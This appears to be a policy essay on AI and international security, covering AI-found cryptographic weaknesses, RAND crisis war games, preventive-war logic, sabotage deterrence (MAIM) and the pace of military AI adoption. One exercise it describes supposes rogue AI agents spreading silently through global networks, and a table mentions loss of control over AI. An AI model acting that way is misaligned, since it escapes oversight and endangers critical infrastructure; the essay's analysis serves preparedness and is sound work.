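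Nobody has published which algorithms the weaknesses affect, so their severity remains unclear. Soghoian (2026) collected the clues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that both main types of encryption on today's web were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that somebody may have found an attack on a common type of elliptic-curve encryption that needs no quantum computer. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the announcements. On 3 December, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Two days later, the companies confirmed that the weaknesses were real, but not that anyone could exploit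 them in practice.

Soghoian also asks whether the NSA knew about the weaknesses before the companies did. If so, the US government already knew the mathematics but still had to react to the news that AI could find it.

The short notice was easier to handle because, by luck, the companies that found the weaknesses were willing to report them and cryptographers had a replacement ready, having spent years preparing for quantum computers. A navy that learned its submarines had become detectable would have no other kind of fleet ready to replace them.

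The NSA is now considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive AI cryptography research and give the agency a first look at important findings. A first look would improve the agency's warning, but stopping the research would worsen it, because the companies could no longer discover what a rival's AI might find. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. Soghoian expects foreign companies to continue the research regardless. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defends the government's right to decide who sees such work.

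### Rehearsing the decision

RAND has used hundreds of role-play simulations to study how officials might handle an AI crisis at short notice, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. A typical simulation has the same format as the rogue-AI exercise described earlier, with 10 to 16 players who do no preparation and a facilitator who plays the National Security Advisor. The players receive a briefing on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend a response. A second briefing then changes the situation, usually for the worse. Notetakers record what the players tried to learn and what they wished they had.

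RAND's Two Moonshots exercise is the closest thing to a test of strategic warning. RAND ran the scenario six times, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes it. The players first learned from intelligence reports that China's Communist Party had launched a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI itself and asked for government support.

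The players had no good way to check either claim. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage, and their advice depended on whether they assumed it would. Those who believed in a lasting advantage favoured aggressive steps that would bypass normal government procedures. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to slow China down or speed up American companies, while those who worried most about safety would have given up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Many recommended more investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving AI companies access to classified data.

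The cryptography disclosures were easier to judge than a company's claim to have built AGI. A government can check a proposed attack on a code by examining the mathematics or running the attack, but it has no comparable test for AGI.

The Robot Insurgency exercise, in which silent AI agents spread through the world's networks, began after warning had failed. Smith and colleagues report that the players wanted a way to identify the attacker and a way to shut down particular machines instead of all of them, possibly with switches built into the hardware. They also asked for backups for finance, food and health care, a private channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI, and some means of counterattack. Their ideas for counterattack ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some players thought that citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves,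 but others feared that the public would wreck equipment the country needed.

The players did find some measures worth taking no matter who was responsible, and called them "no-regret" responses. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military command networks, isolating suspect data centres, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Such measures are useful when warning is poor, because leaders can start on them before they know what they face.

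### How much the exercises can prove

RAND's Rich Girven says the exercises are meant to improve preparedness, not to predict events. That is the right way to read them, because the designers decide what happens. RAND's analysts also adjusted the Robot Insurgency scenario between runs and chose which parts of the discussion to report as key issues.

The mix of players is another limitation. Eleven of the 17 current and former officials in Robot Insurgency took part in the same run, which had no analysts. In the other three runs, analysts outnumbered officials 33 to six. RAND also looked for people who already worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, whereas a real meeting of the president's advisers would probably include more people who had never thought about it.

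The exercises are better evidence of missing preparations. If experienced officials cannot name a plan, an office or a list of machines to disconnect, either none exists or the people who would need it do not know about it. Both are problems in a crisis that lasts days. But a player's wish for a capability does not prove that it would help. RAND plans to test this by running the scenario again and giving the players some of what they asked for. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from ten runs of a later exercise, with 119 participants, in which an AI-designed virus escapes and causes a pandemic.

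Canada's government tried a broader method, considering several possible worlds in 2030 rather than managing one crisis. On 26 March 2025, its Privy Council Office, which advises the prime minister, and the research institute CIGI brought about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives to Ottawa for a day. The scenarios varied in how capable AI becomes, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. They included a stall in which AI hardly improves, rival superintelligences, a single country with the only superintelligence, and a superintelligence that nobody controls.

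*AI National Security Scenarios* describes five possible paths for AI to 2030, from "stall" to "exponential", but does not give their probabilities. On the "fast" path AI improves rapidly, while on the "accelerating" path it may also automate much of AI research. Someone who saw only released products might be unable to tell these two paths apart for a year or more, so the government would need the companies' internal figures to know which one AI was on.

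The Ottawa format suits preparations that take years, such as international agreements, because it makes officials consider futures they might otherwise dismiss. RAND's format shows what officials would do with a week's notice and contradictory reports, which the Ottawa format does not. The Ottawa organisers wrote the scenarios in advance, and their initiative exists to promote international governance of AI, so it is unsurprising that the recommendations feature international governance prominently.

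The leading AI companies are foreign to Canada, so a Canadian minister would probably learn of a breakthrough from one of them or from Washington. The American exercises did not have to consider this further difficulty. Anthropic and OpenAI took their cryptographic findings to the US government. According to one source in the Geo News report, Washington may now classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and forbid them to see it.

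## Would fear of a rival's lead cause war, and could threats of sabotage prevent it?

Leaders who learn that a rival is close to superintelligence might speed up their own programme, negotiate or attack. A state launches a preventive attack because it expects to be much weaker later. Whether fear of AI could provoke such an attack depends largely on what the weaker country can expect if it waits.

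### A promise that nobody can enforce

Suppose country A is about to make a leap in AI that would let it dominate country B. Neither wants a war, so A promises to treat B well afterwards. B can't rely on the promise, because after the leap A could break it and B could do nothing in response. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It arises even if A's leaders are sincere, since they can't bind whoever governs A later.

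A hypothetical example shows how this could lead to war. Suppose everything that countries A and B are competing for, now and later, is worth 1. In a war today, B would have a 0.5 chance of winning everything and would lose 0.1 from the fighting, so attacking now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to B. After A's leap in AI, B's chance of winning would be only 0.1, and the loss from fighting would cancel that out. B would then gain nothing by resisting, so A could take everything.

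If a share *s* of the total lies after the leap, the most A can offer B for keeping the peace is everything that comes before it, or 1 − *s*. B therefore gains by attacking when:

0.4 > 1 − *s*, which means *s* > 0.6

Above 60 per cent, A cannot prevent war even by handing over everything it has today. Countries that expect an intelligence explosion would probably put *s* very high, because most of the wealth and power they could ever have would come after it.

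B may doubt that the leap will happen. Suppose that 90 per cent of what is at stake lies in the future, and that B puts the chance of a leap at *p*. If the leap never comes, B stays as strong as it is now, and A has to leave it at least the 0.4 that it could expect from fighting. If A concedes no more than that, peace is worth:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 × (1 − *p*) = 0.46 − 0.36*p*

This falls below 0.4 once *p* is above one in six. B might then start a war even if it thought the leap would probably never happen.

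The example assumes that the winner of a war takes everything for good, that B cares only about its average result, and that A can neither give up the leap nor share it. The answer also depends on the numbers. If A would split the future evenly should no leap occur, B would attack only if it thought the chance of a leap was above one in three. If the leap were certain but cut B's chance of winning only to 0.4, B would attack only when more than about 86 per cent of the total lay after the leap. If B lost half of everything at stake by going to war, as it might in a nuclear war, it would never gain by attacking.

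B's decision depends on what it believes about the leap, so it could go to war over a technology that would never have arrived. Beliefs about a lasting advantage shaped the players' advice in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise. RAND's Karl Mueller also stresses the role of beliefs in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), and cites Japan in 1941 as a case of desperation driving a state into a disastrous war. He advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces. The US government would find this hard to do, because AI companies looking for investors have good reason to oversell AGI and they shape opinion more than the government does.

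Mueller does not think war is likely. Leaders tend to avoid large risks when they recognise them, and China's leaders might prefer to let American companies reach AGI first and then put it to use faster. In that case they would want to steal the research rather than destroy it.

As a way for A to bind itself, Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) that the United States could write a rule into its AI models. The rule would forbid them to help overthrow foreign governments, or to let anyone build a successor without the same rule. Delaney doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit. China would also need some way to check that the models in use really contained the rule. The same essay adds, more hopefully, that a state able to defeat any rival might still find it expensive to do so, and might prefer to trade.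 The commitment problem is less severe if A would lose more than it gained by dominating its rival.

### Whether a leap could defeat a nuclear deterrent

In the example, the leap cuts B's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.1. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could cause a similar drop for a country with nuclear weapons. Such a country can destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon concludes that even enormous AI-driven growth would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

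To escape this, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. The first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. A missile defence would not stop bombs delivered in other ways, such as by smuggling. If AI made submarines easy to detect at sea, the United States could keep its missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could keep its own in Lake Baikal, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them.

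Fearon admits that no defence would work against an AI that could do anything the laws of physics allow, including controlling the minds of generals. Fearon thought that strong encryption, combined with printed tables of random codes, could secure communications with nuclear forces. This safeguard now looks weaker because Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography in use. The printed codes should still be secure, since they don't depend on the mathematics behind that cryptography.

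Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos are less confident than Fearon. They describe several ways AI could make deterrence fail, including a breakthrough that prevents the United States from responding to an attack. Much of their disagreement with Fearon is about time. Fearon expects a threatened state to find countermeasures, but a state that needs ten years to modify its warheads might be vulnerable for part of that decade. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore a weakened deterrent could themselves be dangerous, and that in a severe crisis each side might fear the other was about to strike first.

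AI could also weaken deterrence by making attackers harder to identify. If the victim has only a 20 per cent chance of identifying the attacker, the expected punishment is a fifth of what it would be if identification were certain. Satellites can detect a missile launch, and scientists can trace the source of a nuclear explosion by analysing its remains. A sophisticated cyberattack would be harder to trace, as would an engineered disease that spread for a long time before anyone fell ill. AI could also fabricate evidence against someone else. Mueller notes, however, that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage.

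The third danger in the Los Alamos paper is that a small crisis turns into a large war without the usual stages in between. A hostile act short of war, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack, could have far larger effects than either side expected. If one country led in AI by a few months, that lead might look so valuable that a rival bombed its data centres. Governments have not agreed how serious an attack on a data centre would be, or whether the scientists inside would be lawful targets if armed forces were using their AI. Armies of machines might also make political leaders more willing to fight, because fewer of their own people would die. Generous and colleagues want governments to negotiate, before such a crisis, rules on attacking AI infrastructure.

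### The race as a game

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games, beginning with a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. Their economies grow most if both countries cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. The invented payoffs below have this structure. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

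| | B cooperates | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A sabotages | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If B sabotages, A gets 2 by sabotaging too and 0 by cooperating. B faces the same choice, so both sabotage and get 2 each, though each would get 3 if both cooperated.

Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate. With the payoffs above, a threat to stop cooperating for good after a betrayal is enough to keep both sides cooperating, provided each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. One possible explanation is that a decisive weapon could end the game, so a country that expects to win permanently has little reason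 to fear what happens in later rounds.

Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that both countries share, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI and AI that does not do what its developers intend. Suppose each country that chooses sabotage also takes risks that lower both countries' payoffs by *L*. If *L* is below 1, each country still does better by choosing sabotage. If *L* is above 2, cooperation is better whatever the other country does. Between 1 and 2, each country wants to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate, and to sabotage if it expects sabotage. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. Reassurance can change the outcome in a stag hunt, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it only makes a country easier to exploit.

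*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND study, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, also uses game theory to study this choice. According to RAND's summary, fear of giving the other side a decisive edge pushes governments to race, but they can cooperate if both judge that the risks of haste outweigh the benefits of arriving first. A philosophy teacher rejects the more pessimistic model in the title of an online essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*.

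The models show which beliefs would support cooperation, but they can't measure *L*. They also treat each country as a single player, but in the United States private companies make many of the decisions. A company may lose much less from a shared catastrophe than the country would.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes using the incentive for sabotage as a deterrent. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. They have reason to do so whether or not the rival can control a superintelligence, because a rival that keeps control can dominate everyone else and one that loses control puts everyone in danger. A government that expects sabotage should decide that a dash for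 superintelligence is not worth starting.

States would begin with covert sabotage, such as damaging a training run so that the model turns out badly. They would then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, as a last resort, attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the other side a chance to back down.

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as both a description of the world and a proposal. Spies already watch foreign AI companies, and military hackers already prepare attacks on foreign computers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that leading data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, that most AI companies have weak security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They think states without agreed rules would attack each other's projects unpredictably.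 They want governments to discuss red lines, publish the steps they would take, avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation, and eventually allow inspections.

The claim that MAIM is already the default is hard to confirm. States could plainly sabotage AI projects, but that ability alone does not amount to a system of deterrence. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, asks why, apart from export controls, states were not already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects. If MAIM were the default, someone should be able to say what would trigger sabotage.

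### Visibility and red lines

A state can act in time only if it knows what its rival is doing. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, expected each side to watch the other so anxiously that they could end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". MIRI also finds the proposal circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win access for inspectors, but without inspectors a state may not know when to carry it out.

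Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals would gradually improve visibility. They are right that this danger exists without MAIM, but misreading a rival's progress is more dangerous if both sides have already agreed that such progress justifies an attack.

Inspection might eventually help. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage suggests that countries could account for how they use most of their advanced chips, leaving only a small amount of unexplained "dark compute". Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the murky period before AGI is the most dangerous and that a faster, more open race could be safer. But in the example of A and B, greater openness would prevent a war only if it clearly showed that no leap was coming. If it clearly showed that one was, B would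 be more likely to attack.

The red line is another weakness. Hendrycks has proposed drawing it at a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that companies approach that point gradually, so a government could move forward in steps too small to justify an attack. For example, AI's share of Anthropic's research work rose between March and August 2026, but there was no month when a rival had an obvious reason to act. MIRI also considers it plausible that progress could be too fast for other states to respond once research is fully automated.

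Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have an intelligence explosion taking months or years, and that vague threats often work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows the exact threshold, and nobody has tested it by taking down the American power grid. A rival would also learn from the early, milder acts of sabotage that it had gone too far.

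The comparison with the power grid is only partly convincing. The two sides could agree that an attack on the grid had happened, because everyone would notice if the lights went out, but they might not agree that a company had automated its research. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can see. States would then have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

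### Dispersed chips and escalation

Threats of sabotage also depend on sabotage working. MIRI points out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. AI chips vary in design and ownership. Operators can disconnect them once they notice an attack and restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. In the war games that MIRI's writer had seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but stopped neither. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

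Even effective sabotage may not deter a determined state. Rehman and colleagues observe that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so it might as well try. Suppose that success is worth 100, that sabotage works with a chance of *q*, and that being sabotaged costs the state *k* more than stopping voluntarily. Racing pays when:

100 × (1 − *q*) > *k* × *q*

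If there is no punishment beyond the sabotage itself (*k* = 0), racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to work. If *k* is 50, the threat of sabotage deters racing once sabotage works more than two-thirds of the time. The threat therefore needs to include some extra punishment, which is why MIRI fears it would grow into threats against power stations, ports or cities.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a state might race anyway. They argue that MAIM would still help, because protecting a project against sabotage would use up money and time that the state could otherwise spend on research. If it ignored several warnings, other governments would also have clearer evidence of its intentions. This is a more modest claim than deterrence, because the race would still take place, though more slowly and under attack.

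The most serious objection is that sabotage could start the war it is meant to prevent. A country that saw foreign missiles hit its data centres might not believe that the attacker was targeting only AI, because its banks, hospitals and armed forces may depend on the same machines. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is itself aggressive and that sabotage can be self-defence. They expect governments to accept this view eventually, as happened with nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also expect the gradual steps to leave time for negotiation.

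That last expectation conflicts with the fear that makes MAIM plausible. A state that thinks its rival is months from an unbeatable lead may not want to spend those months on mild warnings. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

Delaney estimates the probability that the whole argument holds, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that in that case China would attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The estimates are one researcher's judgements,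 and small changes to them alter the result considerably. Adding 10 percentage points to each gives 39 per cent, while subtracting 10 gives 15 per cent. Even 15 per cent is high for events that include attacks between nuclear powers.

### Sabotage before, retaliation after

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses MAD's logic by relying on the threat to strike first, whereas MAD discouraged first strikes because both sides could still retaliate.

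| | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage under MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A nuclear attack | A judgement that a rival's AI project has become too dangerous |
| When it happens | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Effect of waiting | Surviving weapons can still retaliate | The chance to stop the project may disappear |
| Need to identify the other side | The victim must know who attacked | The saboteur must know which project to attack, but can stay anonymous |

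The greatest difference between nuclear deterrence and threats of AI sabotage is whether a leader can safely wait. A president who receives a doubtful report of a missile launch can hold back if the country's submarines are safe, because they could still retaliate later. There is no such fallback after a doubtful report of an AI breakthrough, because a successful rival might make later sabotage impossible. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, lists a clear red line first among the conditions that make mutual assured destruction work, but a research project has no line as clear as a nuclear explosion.

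Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM is pre-emption, and say it is unfair to judge it by the standards of retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, and hope only that it will provide some years to build something more stable. Iran is an awkward precedent because it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China, Russia and the United States have them.

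### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr's proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", is almost the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would work together against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would also gather as much intelligence as it could on the other's progress and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, they would make their societies harder to damage, with better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and plans for operating during disruptions.

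A promise not to attack has its own commitment problem, and Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for promises to be enough. Promises are more believable if an attack would achieve little, so the proposal centres on resilience. It also depends on superintelligence arriving in many small steps, and in some fields long before others, so that no country ever faces a single moment of defeat. If a country did face such a moment, it could break a promise it had kept until then.

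Mazarr's reading of Chinese opinion supports the plan for now. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Delaney likewise notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. In the example of A and B, that would mean a low *p* and no reason to attack. This peace is fragile because one convincing breakthrough could change those opinions within weeks.

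Frelinger and Mueller suggest preparing for either outcome. Under their "AGI Rideout" strategy, the United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals produced them. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The strategy draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond.

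Resilience reduces the incentive for a preventive attack. If A's data centres and networks are hard to destroy, B gains less by attacking today. In the example, when the leap is certain to happen and B's chance of winning a war now is 0.5, B attacks only if more than 60 per cent of what is at stake lies after the leap. Cutting that chance to 0.3 raises the threshold to 80 per cent. If B is resilient too, the leap weakens it less, and B has less reason to panic. This reasoning holds even if the leap is uncertain or never comes, so B doesn't have to trust A's intentions or know exactly how far A's research has got.

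However, Mueller points out that a government pays for defences before it knows whether anyone will attack, and that an adversary can look for whatever remains unprotected. Spare data centres and strict security would also slow AI companies, which have the influence to resist such measures if they don't see the need. A country that builds counters to a rival's new weapons may also seem to be preparing its own attack.

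MAIM and Rideout give opposite advice about protecting data centres, so a government can't fully adopt both. Under MAIM, data centres should stay exposed enough for rivals to disable them, and a government that buries its computers may look as if it is preparing to race for dominance. Under Rideout, that exposure makes an attack more likely. Delaney suggests that those who prefer MAIM should build data centres in remote places, away from critical military and civilian sites, so that sabotage kills fewer people. They should also use less than the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see what is happening inside. But weaker security would make it easier for criminals and terrorists to steal the models.

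Mueller thinks better ways to trace covert attacks would help under any strategy, and Delaney says the same of research on verifying agreements and on making AI systems behave as intended. American and Chinese officials could also begin talking about AI risks without first settling whether data centres should be easy or hard to destroy.

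## Are existing frameworks good enough if AI's effects arrive slowly?

A preventive attack on a rival's AI programme makes sense only if the rival's lead would turn into power quickly. Many people who study military history and technology doubt that it would. If they are right, governments will usually have years to see a change coming and respond, and most existing planning methods will keep working.

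### Inventing a weapon and learning to use it

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) argues that adopting a military innovation well has mattered more than inventing it. He uses the case of the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918. That navy was the best in the world at using battleships, and at first it wanted carriers mainly to launch aircraft that would spot targets for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships, and they transformed naval warfare by using carriers as floating airfields that could strike on their own. Similarly, every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph in the mid-19th century, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and command a large army quickly.

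Under Horowitz's "adoption capacity" theory, innovations spread more slowly when they require more money or upheaval. Money is a high barrier for expensive hardware with no commercial use, such as stealth aircraft. Upheaval is greatest when an innovation changes what an organisation thinks its job is, or threatens the status of the people who run it. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. American forces found it easier to adopt Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse drone video, because it threatened nobody's career. Horowitz blames bureaucratic resistance for their decision not to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on carriers by itself.

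Industrial strength also affects how well a country can exploit a new technology. *Engines of power*, a study of electricity and AI in military history, notes that Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904. But Russia's electrical industry was too weak to exploit the wider shift to military electrification, and Britain became a leader in it instead.

A country that develops a technology first can lose its lead if it adopts the technology slowly. Suppose country A trains a powerful model in January 2028, and its army takes three years to learn to use it well. Country B matches the model a year later, but its army needs only 18 months. B's forces are ready in July 2030, six months before A's. The Modern War Institute at West Point questions whether breakthroughs in American laboratories will give the United States a lasting military advantage that others can't copy. Horowitz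 did not rule out such an advantage, which would be more likely if the best military AI came from defence research with no civilian equivalent, or if only the richest countries could afford the computing power.

A slow arrival would be mostly reassuring for planners. An army that reorganises around AI has to recruit different people, rewrite its manuals and hold exercises, and foreign intelligence services can observe much of that. Planners could then still rely on the assumptions that technology changes more slowly than defence programmes and that the state can see danger coming.

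But Horowitz wrote only about narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task. None of the historical innovations, such as the aircraft carrier, could help its owner adopt it. An AI that matched human experts could help by drafting the new manuals, tutoring the officers and simulating the exercises, although the admirals would still have to agree to the change.

### Fast progress in AI, slow change in institutions

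People can expect rapid progress in AI and still doubt that society will change as quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving fast and call AI a transformative technology. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. In their view, many heads of AI companies overlook the obstacles to turning capabilities into results, and so do some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing AI down. They think defenders of existing professions and rules understand these obstacles but tend to treat them as fixed.

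Their main example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and argues that adoption lags decades behind invention where safety is critical.

The same reasoning applies to weapons. A new drone might take ten years to introduce, with two years for design, three for testing and building a factory, and five for training crews and reorganising units. If AI did the design work instantly, the programme would still take eight years. If AI also halved the time for the other stages, it would take four.

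How long institutions would delay AI's effects depends on whether anyone can make those institutions move faster. Kapoor and colleagues want people to try, and ask, for example, whether computer simulation could replace some drug testing. A government at war would have an even stronger motive to cut delays, so planners shouldn't assume that peacetime delays would last.

Security officials report the same obstacles. For *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI interviewed senior figures in American national security, many of whom thought adoption would be decisive. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared an army that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Pruet and colleagues add that factories first used electricity simply to replace a central source of mechanical power, and that people may still be using AI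 in a similarly limited way. If so, part of the delay could end abruptly once somebody finds a better way to use existing models.

### From a lead in AI to a victory

Adopting AI well does not guarantee that a country benefits from it. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026), by Andrew Lohn, describes a sequence in which a country develops AI, deploys it, gains a particular advantage over a competitor, and uses that advantage to win something it wants. The last step requires what Lohn calls a theory of victory, an account of how the advantage leads to success despite the adversary's efforts to stop it.

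Lohn examines eight types of competitive advantage, with examples from game theory, sport, chess, cybersecurity and finance. In each type, better AI can be decisive, substantial, negligible or counterproductive. Lohn expects AI to be decisive in some cases but thinks that countermeasures and shortages of other resources will limit how many. An army with excellent AI for choosing targets gains little if it runs out of missiles in a week. A lead in AI may also be too small or too brief to matter.

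Lohn sorts theories of victory into six kinds, including cooperation, dominance and denial. Under cooperation, countries share the supply chain and the rewards. Under dominance, the stronger side imposes its will and the weaker has little recourse. Under denial, a country stops its adversaries from reaching their goals. Lohn identifies dominance as the main American approach to AI, and lists export controls and intellectual property protection as forms of denial. Export controls can slow a rival's AI, but the United States still has to decide what to do with the time it gains.

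Jim Mitre, who lists the sudden appearance of a wonder weapon among his five problems, also thinks that being first is not enough. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025), which he wrote with Kahl, describes at least five races between the United States and China, including races to bring AI into security organisations and into the economy.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines how it would change American and Chinese power. The paper argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. AGI would have to do specific, valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, which might prove unworkable in some cases. The table lists the five mechanisms CNAS identifies, with our own examples of how each might help or harm a country.

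| Mechanism | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth and production | More output and tax revenue | Money spent on AGI where cheaper methods would have worked |
| Influence over the information environment | People abroad rely on its AI for news and advice | Foreign governments distrust its AI and ban it |
| New military capabilities | Better planning and weapons | Dependence on systems that an enemy can hack |
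| Large-scale misalignment or loss of control | A rival suffers the accident and falls behind | Its own AI damages its economy or armed forces |
| Political effects at home and abroad | New wealth makes the government popular | Job losses cause unrest |

A country could gain power through one mechanism and lose it through another, so its position in the AI race would not reliably indicate its power. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that China's AI community is not guided by the pursuit of AGI as Silicon Valley's is, and may never be. An American planner who assumes that China is sprinting towards AGI could mistake ordinary Chinese investment in useful AI for part of that effort.

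CNAS still wants American officials to rehearse when and how they might stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. By contrast, CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026) argues that even China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the United States, partly because of American nuclear deterrence. Like Fearon's, this argument applies to invasion but not to an engineered virus or an uncontrolled AI system.

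### Where slow adoption gives little protection

Under Horowitz's own theory, the case for continuity is weakest for software, because capabilities that depend on it often spread faster than those that depend on hardware. The American MQ-9 Reaper, for example, is an armed drone that a pilot flies remotely. An autonomous version would differ only in its software and would look the same from outside, so a country could change what its whole fleet can do without building anything a satellite could photograph.

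Horowitz left open how fast military AI would spread. If it grows out of commercial software, it is likely to spread quickly and erode the inventor's lead, which would reduce the risk of permanent domination. This would do less to protect the first country attacked, which could suffer great damage from a new cyberattack in the weeks before it acquired the same method, and having the method would not repair its networks.

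In such cases, slow institutions can prolong the danger. Suppose an attacker can use a new hacking technique on the day AI discovers it, while defenders fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every six months. A quarter of the systems are still vulnerable after a year, and it takes three and a half years to bring the share below 1 per cent. The attacker has almost nothing to adopt, so slow adoption delays only the defence. The weaknesses that AI companies found in current cryptography raise this problem, and the Hugging Face attack also didn't depend on any army changing its doctrine.

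Factories, armies and laws change slowly even if research is fast. A better missile, like the submarine sensors discussed earlier, would take years to build in useful numbers, and rivals would probably notice. Unless robots greatly speed up manufacturing, ministries can therefore keep long programmes for ships and ammunition, with regular checks on the science behind them. They need a much faster process for networks, codes and software. Slow legal change obstructs a leader who wants to misuse AI, but it also delays rules that would prevent the misuse.

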